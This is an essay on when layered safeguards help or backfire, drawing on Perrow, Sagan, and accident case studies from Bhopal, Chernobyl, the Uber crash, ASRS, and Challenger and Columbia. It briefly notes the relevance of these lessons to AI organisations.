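Few people seem to criticise defence in depth in discussions of AI. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, a forum post on AI safety, OscarD (2025) reports only ever hearing people refer to it positively. Critics in other fields have questioned the strategy for decades, and some argue that an extra safeguard can make an accident more likely.

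The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain that the theory depends on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means a change in one part rapidly affects others, leaving operators little time to respond. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the design, and he thought people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

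On this theory, adding safeguards does not solve the problem, because every safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of the zirconium that engineers had installed as an additional safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Dulac and his co-authors accept Perrow's point about redundancy but reject his pessimism. They write that Perrow treated redundancy as the only way to make a system safer, although engineers can also remove hazards, simplify designs or loosen the coupling between parts. In air traffic control, one of their examples, controllers simplify the system by dividing the sky into sectors and limiting how one sector hands aircraft to the next, and they keep aircraft far enough apart that there is time to correct a mistake before it causes a collision.

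The same authors note that accidents can happen even when no component has failed, because working parts can interact dangerously. This is a problem for the Swiss cheese model, which attributes accidents to holes in the safeguards. It is also a problem for the worked model above, because a probability of failure doesn't account for harm from a layer that works exactly as its designers intended.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to station more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could reduce security for three reasons. The first is common-mode error, which here means that a new guard may be working for the attackers and able to disable the whole force. The second is social shirking, in which each guard relaxes because others are on duty. The third is overcompensation,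 in which managers take greater risks because they believe they have protection to spare.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of common-mode error. Suppose each guard has an even chance of noticing an intruder and a 1-in-1,000 chance of being a traitor who can defeat all the others. With five guards, the security force fails about 3.6 percent of the time, mostly because nobody notices the intruder. With ten, it fails 1.1 percent of the time. With 20, the rate rises to 2 percent, because an intruder would almost never escape notice but the chance of hiring a traitor has doubled. Shirking can cancel the benefit of adding guards even sooner. If a guard working alone misses 10 percent of intruders, two guards who each miss 32 percent because they rely on each other will do no better.

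In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn replied to Sagan that a larger force can require two guards to be present at every critical post, while a small one may not have enough people to do so. This rule makes a single traitor less likely to defeat everyone. In the example, the assumption that makes 20 guards worse than ten would then no longer hold.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's reasoning by simulating a simple security force that gradually added guards. The results supported two of the three mechanisms. Common-mode error made the larger force less secure, and shirking wasted effort and worsened that effect. Overcompensation did not make adding guards backfire. The simulation shows what would follow if guards behaved as Sagan supposed, but not how often real guards behave that way.

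### Where redundancy has worked

Aviation and nuclear power have used redundancy with considerable success. James Reason wrote in 1990 that many hazardous technologies had become "largely proof against single failures", which he called an enormous engineering achievement. But he thought that elaborate defences also make a system harder for its operators to understand.

Twin-engine airliners show why backups need to fail independently. For routes up to three hours' flying time from an airport, US rules generally require an engine type that shuts down in flight no more than about once every 50,000 hours. At that rate, if engine failures are independent, the chance that the second engine also stops during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. That calculation doesn't hold when one cause can stop both engines, as in January 2009, when a flock of geese disabled both engines of the airliner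 that landed on the Hudson River in New York.

Mechanics can also be a shared cause of failure. In May 1983, an Eastern Air Lines jet flying from Miami lost oil from all three engines because maintenance staff had fitted the same part to each engine without its rubber seals. The crew restarted one engine and landed safely. Rules for long flights by twin-engine airliners now tell airlines to avoid having one mechanic do the same job on both engines during a single visit, or to add checks if they cannot avoid it. This maintenance practice makes both engines less likely to fail because of the same mistake.

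Duplicate safety systems can fail together when one accident can damage them all. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. Cables for supposedly separate safety systems ran close together, so the fire disabled one reactor's emergency core cooling systems. Operators managed to cool the reactor by other means. US regulators later required plants to separate duplicate shutdown equipment with fire barriers or a minimum distance.

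Separating safeguards protects only against causes of failure that somebody has considered. The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had plenty of back-up generators, but most were vulnerable to the same wave. In March 2011, a tsunami flooded generators or the electrical equipment that connected them. Four reactors lost back-up power, and three of their cores melted.

The successes therefore only partly refute Perrow and Sagan. Redundancy worked where somebody looked for shared causes of failure and made others remove them. For both engine maintenance and reactor cables, outside regulators set the rules, and near-disasters showed why the rules were necessary.

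### Bhopal

The Union Carbide pesticide factory at Bhopal, India, had more safeguards than the three in the worked model. It stored methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid that boils at 39°C and reacts violently with water. On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank holding about 40 tonnes of it. The reaction heated the liquid until the pressure opened a relief valve, and gas spread over the neighbouring houses. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Safety culture and accidents* (2016), nearly 2,000 people died within a short time and tens of thousands were injured. Later estimates of the death toll are much higher.

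How the water got in is still in dispute. Some investigators blamed workers who had washed nearby pipes without first sealing off the tank, while the company blamed sabotage. In either case, several safeguards should have limited the harm:

- **Refrigeration** was supposed to keep the MIC near 0°C, so that any reaction would start slowly. Managers had shut the unit down in June 1984 to save money, and staff had drained its coolant for use elsewhere.
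- **A temperature alarm** was supposed to warn operators if the liquid became too warm. Without refrigeration, the tank was normally warmer than the alarm's setting, so the alarm could not reveal a new rise.
- **The operators** were supposed to notice trouble on their instruments. One of them saw the pressure rise at about 11 pm but did not treat it as an emergency, partly because the instruments were often wrong. Managers had also cut the number of people on each shift.
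- **A spare tank** was supposed to stay empty so that operators could move MIC into it. Its gauge showed that it already held some, and nobody used it.
- **A scrubber** was supposed to neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda. Staff had put it on standby after MIC production stopped in October, and its designers had planned for a much smaller release.
- **A flare tower** was supposed to burn gas that got past the scrubber. Staff had removed a corroded section of its pipe and had not yet replaced it.
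- **Water jets** were supposed to bring down gas in the open air, but the water did not reach the top of the vent from which the gas escaped.
- **A public siren** was supposed to warn the neighbours. Workers sounded it briefly and then turned it off, following a procedure intended to avoid alarming people over small leaks.

At Bhopal, the refrigeration, scrubber and flare were all out of service together for weeks. If these three and the spare tank had each been unavailable 10 percent of the time, independently, all four would have been unavailable together one time in 10,000. The Joint Research Centre reports that the plant was unprofitable and that its owners were running it down, which helps explain the idle refrigeration unit, the missing pipe and the smaller crew. Rasmussen names Bhopal among the accidents that resulted from steady pressure to cut costs rather than from independent failures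 that happened to coincide.

Cost cutting in 1984 explains only part of the failure, because the size of the scrubber and the reach of the water jets were earlier design decisions that careful maintenance would not have changed. If all the equipment had been working, the refrigeration would probably have helped most, by slowing the reaction and giving operators time to act. The scrubber and flare could have handled only part of such a large release.

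The factory also did not have to keep so much MIC. The chemical was only an intermediate in making pesticide, and a plant can use an intermediate as it is produced instead of storing tonnes of it. A smaller stock would have limited the release however badly managers ran the refrigeration unit. Open land around the factory would also have given the neighbours some protection, but shantytowns stood next to the site. Strict government inspectors might have noticed that the refrigeration was off, but the Joint Research Centre's account raises the question of how safe such plants can be where local authorities apply little scrutiny.

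## How people respond to safeguards: reliance, workarounds and switching them off

At Bhopal, managers and staff had taken several safeguards out of service before the accident. Safeguards that are still working can also change how people behave. A nurse may stop reading labels because a scanner checks them, and a driver with better brakes may follow other cars more closely. If adding a control makes people less careful, the two layers in the floor-and-ceiling claim are not separate.

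### Relying on the machine

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automating an industrial plant can make its operators' work harder. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators with the tasks they can't automate. These are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

The psychologist Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

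Taking over is also difficult, because skills fade without practice and someone who has only been watching has a weaker grasp of what the plant is doing. At manually controlled plants, operators might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time, and needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never get that experience. She suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because people rarely have to step in.

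Researchers now call the decline in checking "automation complacency". In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that it arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice or training does not eliminate it. Someone who has seen a machine work a thousand times has good reason to attend to something else, even though the word "complacency" suggests laziness.

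Relying on a good control rarely makes it worthless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a device misses one fault in 100, and that an inspector who comes to rely on it misses 60 in 100 instead of 10. Together they miss six faults in 1,000. That is more than the one in 1,000 they would miss if the inspector had stayed alert, but far fewer than the 100 in 1,000 an alert inspector would miss without the device.

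According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, experiments have established that occasionally returning control to the operator can prevent complacency. This is practical on an aircraft or in a control room, but less so for a safeguard that works in milliseconds.

### Too many alarms

Since people cannot watch a quiet display for long, Bainbridge recommended automatic alarms, but she warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse operators. People who receive many unhelpful alarms also start to dismiss them without much thought, a problem called alert fatigue. Hospital computers, for example, warn doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of such safety alerts.

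Many of those overrides were probably correct, because a doctor may know that a patient has taken both drugs for years without trouble. But the doctor may dismiss an important warning along with the rest.

False alarms usually outnumber real ones when the problem is rare, even if the monitor is accurate. Suppose a monitor makes a million checks, 100 of which involve a real problem. It detects 99 of the 100 and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the harmless cases. Staff receive about 10,100 alarms, and only about one in 100 is real. If they tire of this and investigate only half, they will find about 50 of the 100 problems.

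A less sensitive monitor could protect them better. If it detected only 80 of the 100 problems but raised false alarms on 0.1 percent of the harmless cases, staff would receive about 1,080 alarms. They might investigate every alarm and find all 80 problems. Someone who tested the two monitors without the staff would prefer the more sensitive one.

### Workarounds

Barcode scanners are meant to stop nurses from giving the wrong drug. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine, and the computer raises an alert if they do not match the prescription. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five American hospitals by watching nurses, interviewing staff, attending meetings and analysing computer logs. They found 31 probable causes for 15 kinds of workaround, which are ways of getting the job done without following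 the intended procedure.

Some nurses stuck spare copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes or supply cupboards, or wore them on their sleeves. They could then scan a barcode without going to the patient's bed, and the computer would record a correct check even if the medicine went to somebody else. Others carried several patients' medicines at once, or muted the alarm so it would not wake people.

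The causes were mostly mundane. Batteries died, wristbands got wet or chewed, and labels reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode on some medicines. Some computer carts were too big for the patients' rooms, so they stayed in the corridor, and nurses in the room could not see a warning on the screen.

In one month at four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the barcode system for 10.3 percent of medicines and 4.2 percent of patient checks. Of the 31,772 medicine overrides that the researchers could classify, 24,620 were recorded only as scanning failures. A nurse who has to override the system for faulty barcodes several times a shift learns to expect a bad label, and is then poorly prepared to notice when the problem is a wrong drug.

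The scanners still did some good. Over a year at the same four hospitals, 23,828 alerts, or nearly four for every 1,000 scans of a medicine or patient, apparently led nurses to change what they were doing, for example by fetching a different medicine. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (2008) cites studies in which barcode systems reduced medication errors by 65 to 86 percent, although Koppel and colleagues thought research had not clearly demonstrated such a benefit. Koppel's study did not measure harm to patients, so it cannot show how much the workarounds reduced protection. It may also have missed some workarounds, because the nurses knew somebody was watching.

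Koppel and colleagues doubted that more rules would help. They argued that following the procedure should nearly always be easier than working around it, which means fixing batteries, labels and carts before blaming nurses. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, an observational study in four Dutch hospitals, linked workarounds to nurses having more patients to look after.

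### Risk compensation

People may also respond to a safety device by taking more risks, such as driving faster. Psychologists and economists call this risk compensation. In a well-known example from the 1980s, a Munich taxi company fitted some of its cars with anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard. Aschenbrenner, Biehl and colleagues compared these cars with the company's other taxis over three years, covering 747 accidents. The cars with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents, and observers who rode along found that drivers with these brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less well.

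Such a complete offset seems to be unusual. In the PARTS study, cars with automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without it, and that figure already reflects any drop in their drivers' attention. The two systems may differ because drivers feel anti-lock brakes working and learn what the brakes let them do, whereas automatic braking acts so rarely that most drivers have little chance to adjust to it. If so, managers should expect staff to offset more of the benefit of safeguards they notice every day.

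### Chernobyl

Early on 26 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a slowing turbine could keep cooling pumps running after a loss of outside power. They had disconnected the emergency core cooling system and blocked an automatic shutdown signal. This was easy because staff could bypass some protections by connecting wires to accessible terminals. During the test, a power surge destroyed the reactor.

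At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet officials blamed an improbable series of violations by the operators. According to Nuclear Engineering International, many commentators saw the cause as recklessness in the control room, where poorly trained staff had reportedly disabled every safety system. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which had found the Soviet explanation plausible, revised its view in IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7. New evidence had changed the picture of all three protections that the operators were supposed to have disabled:

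| Protection | The group's view in 1986 | What INSAG-7 concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Staff broke the rules by disconnecting it | The chief engineer had approved this, and it did not affect the accident |
| Shutdown when water in the steam drums is low | Staff disabled it | Protection at a lower water level still worked |
| Shutdown when both turbines stop | Staff disabled it, and it would have saved the reactor | Procedures required staff to disable it at low power, and its signal might have destroyed the reactor sooner |

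A shutdown signal could destroy the reactor because of how its control rods were built. A rod slows the nuclear reaction by absorbing neutrons, but most of these rods also had a graphite section below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the bottom of its channel held water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed the water out and briefly increased the reaction at the bottom of the core. Inserting the rods fully took 18 seconds.

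The reactor was already unstable because, at low power, extra steam in the cooling water increased the reaction, which produced more steam. The advisory group thought inserting the rods was probably a decisive factor in the explosion, so using this safeguard probably did more harm than disabling the others.

Engineers had discovered the fault in the rods in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief design engineer told other plants about it and said design changes would follow, but he did not make them.

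Operators were supposed to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. They thought this limit was meant to keep the power evenly distributed, and did not know that breaking it made the reactor less stable. The computer that calculated the figure took 10 to 15 minutes and was about 50 metres from the control desk. The automatic protection system did not use the figure.

INSAG-7 still criticises the Chernobyl operators. When they could not raise the power to the planned 700 megawatts, they changed the test on the spot and began it at 200. They had also run the reactor at half power for about 11 hours with the emergency cooling disconnected. This did not cause the accident, but INSAG regarded it as a sign that safety culture was absent.

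Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's former deputy chief engineer for operations, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that only the reactor's designers could be blamed. The group countered with the good point that the operators had withdrawn the rods so far that emergency protection would have been compromised even if the rods had been sound.

It nevertheless found that safety culture was deficient throughout Soviet nuclear power, including in the organisations that designed and regulated the reactors. A Soviet commission, whose report the IAEA printed as an annex, cited psychological research that found the Chernobyl staff were no better or worse than staff at other Soviet plants. Replacing them with more typical operators would therefore not have prevented the accident.

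The safeguards at Chernobyl were already defective, and the organisations responsible for them had known for three years, so the accident is a poor example of careless people removing sound safeguards. According to information the group received, engineers later replaced the control rods, cut the time to insert them to 12 seconds and added a faster shutdown system. They also displayed the reactivity figure in the control room and required two keys to bypass a protection.

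### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour with an operator in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, describes the sequence of events.

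Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then the car could not avoid her within the braking limits Uber had set. The software was designed not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to take over.

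The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The Volvo came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had arranged for both to switch off whenever its own software was driving. Streetsblog USA reported Uber's explanation that Volvo's system was meant for a human driver and was incompatible with Uber's. The concern was reasonable, because two systems controlling the same brakes could interfere with each other. But the NTSB found that Uber had not replaced everything the Volvo system could do, and so had removed a layer of protection. The safeguards were off because of a test, as at Chernobyl, and AI companies sometimes switch off a model's safeguards for the same reason.

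Uber had also weakened the human layer. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, while competitors such as General Motors' Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). A camera recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked whether they were following the rules. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

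The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and said an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber had not adequately recognised or guarded against. The board listed the company's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight of such tests.

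Calling the operator the cause and the company's failings contributing factors understates how predictable her behaviour was. Uber gave one person a monitoring job that people are known to do badly, and removed the colleague and the factory braking that might have compensated. The same company decided how well the software, the braking and the operator would work, so they were not independent layers.

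After the crash, Uber made the Volvo warning and braking available again, put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It told the board that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### Safeguards that improve practice

Some safeguards make people work more carefully. A forcing function is a design that prevents the next step until somebody has completed the previous one, or that makes a dangerous action physically impossible. Most automatic cars will not shift out of park until the driver presses the brake pedal. Hospitals can buy spinal syringes whose connectors do not fit intravenous drips, so that a tired doctor cannot easily connect the two by mistake.

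Bainbridge advised checking the effect of an action wherever possible, instead of the order in which somebody carries it out. For example, hospitals used barcode scanners to make sure the right patient got the medicine, but the computer could check only that somebody had scanned a barcode with the patient's number. Scanning a copy on a doorframe passed the check without protecting the patient. A connector that does not fit the wrong port is harder to bypass in this way.

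Controls can also give an organisation information it would not otherwise have. The barcode systems required nurses to give a reason for each override, and hospital staff discussed the results at regular meetings. One hospital group replaced the batteries in all its machines after it learned of the problem. Koppel and colleagues report that changes to the software and hospital policies reduced several of the workarounds. If managers had used the same records to punish nurses, the nurses might have stopped giving honest reasons.

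The management scholars Paul Adler and Bryan Borys drew a similar distinction in 1996 between coercive and enabling rules. Coercive rules are there to make reluctant staff comply, while enabling rules help them do the job well. Adler and Borys described four features of the enabling kind, which also apply to equipment:

- **Repair:** staff can fix a procedure that does not work, or get it fixed, instead of quietly evading it.
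- **Internal transparency:** they can see how the procedure works and why it exists.
- **Global transparency:** they can see how their own task affects the rest of the organisation.
- **Flexibility:** they may depart from the procedure when they have good reason to.

The limit on control rods at Chernobyl lacked internal transparency, because the operators knew the limit but not the danger it protected them from. Nurses could depart from the procedure in the barcode systems, but at first they had little power to repair the faults that made them do so.

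Flexibility is dangerous when a mistake could be catastrophic and the person making it may be under pressure. The wires at Chernobyl allowed this flexibility more than the two-key system did. Staff should be able to challenge any safeguard, but nobody should be able to switch off a critical one alone. A device that is bypassed 5 percent of the time can fail to act one in every 17 times it is needed, so the organisation also needs to know when a bypass begins and ends.

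### When a control supports human care

Whether a control replaces people or helps them should depend on how fast a failure develops. Bainbridge argued that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. The control has to work without human help in these cases, so analysts should not count on a person to intervene. Uber's design broke this rule by leaving the last 1.2 seconds to the operator.

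When a failure takes minutes or longer to develop, a control can support a person who still has a real part in the work. A nurse who reads the label and then scans it has two chances to catch a mistake, but one who scans without reading relies on the scanner alone. She is more likely to keep reading if she has time and the alerts are usually right. Operators also need regular practice at running the process themselves, and Bainbridge recommended a simulator if they cannot practise on the plant.

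A control should also make its own failures obvious. Slides published by NASA on automation in general say that more automation helps more when it works and causes larger problems when it fails. They suggest making its workings more transparent to reduce those problems. Making failures obvious matters most for controls that rarely fail, because their users have the least reason to check them.

Managers can test whether staff are still a separate layer of protection by simulating a failure of the control and seeing whether anyone notices. Bainbridge warned against creating extra failures in the real system because operators would stop trusting it. A simulator or an announced drill is safer. If staff regularly miss the fault in a drill, the organisation should stop counting them as a layer until it has changed their work.

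## How organisational practices prevent accidents, and how they decay

Somebody in an organisation has to schedule the drills that show whether staff would notice a failed control, and somebody has to pay for changes if they would not. According to the second part of the floor-and-ceiling claim, practices like these decide how far safety rises above the baseline and whether it lasts. That is easier to test one practice at a time than for culture as a whole, and accident investigators keep coming back to five practices:

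| Practice | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting without punishment | Accounts of errors and near misses from the people involved | Warnings about a hazard before it hurts anyone | Staff fear for their jobs, or never hear what happened to earlier reports |
| Authority to stop work | A worry, or a measurement beyond an agreed limit | A pause until somebody resolves it | Whoever stops the work gets the blame for the delay, or managers reopen the argument each time |
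| Technical review independent of the schedule | Designs, test results and the assumptions behind them | Approval or refusal | The reviewer's pay or career depends on people who have a deadline to meet |
| Maintenance budget | Money, parts, skilled people and time out of service | Equipment as reliable as its designers assumed | Cuts save money at once, while the damage stays out of sight |
| Action on reports | Warnings from staff, reviewers and inspectors | A changed design, rule or procedure | Nobody has both the duty and the power to make the change |

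Permission to object is worth little if managers can ignore the objection. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the lessons of earlier disasters to AI and argue that an organisation must agree beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive. Their example is the error budget, which companies that run large online services use to limit downtime. A service that promises to be available 99.9 percent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, the team delays new features. Senior managers can usually overrule the delay, but the company deliberately makes this difficult and requires a review afterwards.

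Appointing an official critic may achieve little. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which someone assigned to play devil's advocate had a limited effect because the dissent was not sincere. A reviewer also needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

Organisations can be tempted to cut maintenance to save time as well as money. The US Navy tightened its standards for submarine hulls after the Thresher sank in 1963, and has lost one submarine since, the Scorpion, in 1968. According to Kroll and colleagues, the navy had cut safety-critical work from the Scorpion's planned overhaul to return it to service sooner. The cause of the sinking is still disputed, so the missing work may not have contributed to it.

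### Aviation's confidential reporting system

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned only its own pilots. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach, and all 92 people on board died.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* includes both events in its history of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started the programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

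Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report mistakes and hazards. In return, the FAA promises not to fine them or suspend their licences for a violation that they report within 10 days. The promise does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or cases that reveal incompetence. It also excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

Two analysts with aviation experience screen each report within five working days, and may call the reporter for details. NASA later returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, as proof of filing, and destroys the original. The programme's director told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that the programme had never broken a reporter's confidentiality in its first million reports.

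By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or one for every 278 reports. One alert that year concerned confusing markings on a taxiway at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that it would enlarge the painted X on the closed pavement and move it closer to the runway. Other reports go into a public database or a monthly newsletter. The director also credited the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars pilots from non-essential conversation during critical phases of flight, such as take-off and landing.

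Reports clearly lead to repairs, but nobody can count the accidents they have prevented. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger. It rose from about 400 a month in the early years to 8,841 a month in 2023, while airline travel became much safer, so the increase is probably due to people becoming more willing to report.

Confidentiality also limits what ASRS can do. NASA removes the names of companies as well as people from reports, and NASA (2021) stresses that ASRS is not a whistleblowing or enforcement system. A mechanic whose employer keeps skipping inspections needs another way to report the company.

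### When nobody acts on the reports

NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, so its alerts help only if the organisations that receive them act. The FAA can change flight routes, but it left a dangerous one near Washington's Reagan airport in place for years.

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that pilots and controllers had reported close calls near the airport in the years before. Homendy chairs the NTSB, which investigated both this accident and the Uber crash. The board analysed FAA data from January 2018 to February 2025 and counted 4,067 occasions when an aeroplane and a helicopter on one of two nearby routes came within 1,000 feet of each other, including 348 when they came within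 500 feet.

A helicopter flying at its route's recommended maximum altitude could pass about 75 feet below a landing airliner. FAA rules required officials to review the route every year, but the agency could not produce a record of any review. It also failed to act on recommendations from local controllers, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The board included these failures in the probable cause of the collision.

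Automated controls did not make up for them. The airliner's collision-avoidance system called out "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the crash, but its designers had blocked it from telling pilots to climb or descend when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet, partly to avoid nuisance alerts. The aircraft collided at 278 feet. An alert also sounded in the control tower, where controllers often heard such alerts. Homendy cites research that classed 81 to 87 percent of such alerts as nuisances.

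At that height, safety depended on somebody noticing the pattern in the data and moving the route. The FAA removed that section of the route from its charts about six weeks after the accident, so no technical obstacle had prevented the change. According to Gizmodo, investigators said the agency still had no standard definition of a close encounter. Without one, officials could hardly have agreed beforehand on how many close encounters would force a review, in the way that an error budget sets a limit on downtime.

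### Organisations with few accidents

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that had run dangerous technology for years with few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. If practices matter, these organisations should have good ones. The researchers spent long periods watching people work in the FAA's air traffic control system, at the electricity company PG&E and on US Navy aircraft carriers.

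The navy is strictly hierarchical, but the researchers noticed that the hierarchy relaxed when a carrier's flight deck was busy. Decisions then passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. Even the most junior sailor on deck could suspend flight operations without asking a superior. Crew members also listened in on one another's work and corrected mistakes as they heard them.

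Karl Weick, a psychologist at the University of Michigan who worked with Roberts, described such crews as preoccupied with failure. He and his colleagues retold a story about a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to land bases until the crew found the tool, and they commended the sailor the next day.

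The main objection to this research is that the Berkeley group picked organisations that already had good records. Suppose 100 organisations each have a 2 percent chance of a disaster every year, whatever their staff do. After 20 years, about 67 will have had no disaster. A researcher who visited a few of the 67 would probably notice several shared habits, but could not tell whether the other 33 had them too.

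The Berkeley researchers could reply that they set out to describe how such organisations work, at a time when Perrow's theory of normal accidents suggested that these organisations could not stay safe for long. Luck is also a weaker explanation for a good safety record on an aircraft carrier than at a nuclear plant. A carrier crew may launch and land aircraft more than 100 times a day, so careless work would soon cause accidents. Nuclear plants have so few serious accidents that a badly run one could go for decades without any.

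Carriers may still be a poor model for a business. Dulac and his co-authors, who also criticised Perrow, point out that in peacetime the navy can postpone a training flight when the weather is bad or equipment is not working. A company with a delivery date loses revenue when it waits. A good safety record also does not guarantee that the practices behind it will last. The Potomac collision happened in the national air traffic system that the Berkeley group had admired, although the group studied it about four decades earlier and at other sites.

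### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, with rubber O-rings to seal the joints. The designers did not expect hot gas to reach the rings, but engineers found damage to one after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, and found more after later flights.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's records for a 1996 book on the Challenger accident and found a recurring sequence. Engineers discovered damage to a booster joint and formally reported it as a risk. They analysed the damage and concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, so managers accepted the risk and the shuttle flew again. When more damage appeared, engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design.

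Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from the rules because nothing bad has followed yet. On her account, the managers followed NASA's review procedures and accepted slightly more at each step, without being reckless or needing to break any rules.

A run of successes is weak evidence that a risk is small. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If every launch had a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, there would still be a 38 percent chance that the first 24 all succeeded. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, heard estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle that ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones.

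On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA to wait because cold stiffens the boosters' rubber seals. On the coldest previous launch, at 12°C, more hot gas had leaked past a seal than on any other. The forecast was for temperatures near freezing. NASA managers challenged the advice, partly because a seal had also been damaged on a warm day, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

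The discussion that evening had focused on flights with damaged rings. When the commission added the flights without damage, it found that heat had damaged the rings on 3 of the 20 flights with joints at 19°C or warmer, and on all four flights with joints at 17°C or colder. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven.

The engineers were free to speak, and managers at both organisations listened to them, but as Kroll and colleagues point out, permission to dissent was not enough.

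NASA then redesigned the joint and created a new safety office. But in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing about 82 seconds after launch. NASA's specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris, but it had shed foam on more than 80 percent of the 79 flights with usable pictures, and managers had come to see this as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. The shuttle broke up on its way home, killing seven people.

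The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam strike. As they had the night before the Challenger launch, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although managers should have demanded proof that it was safe. The safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding. The programme had lost roughly 40 percent of its purchasing power over about a decade, and its managers were under pressure to meet a space station deadline. The board recommended a technical authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule.

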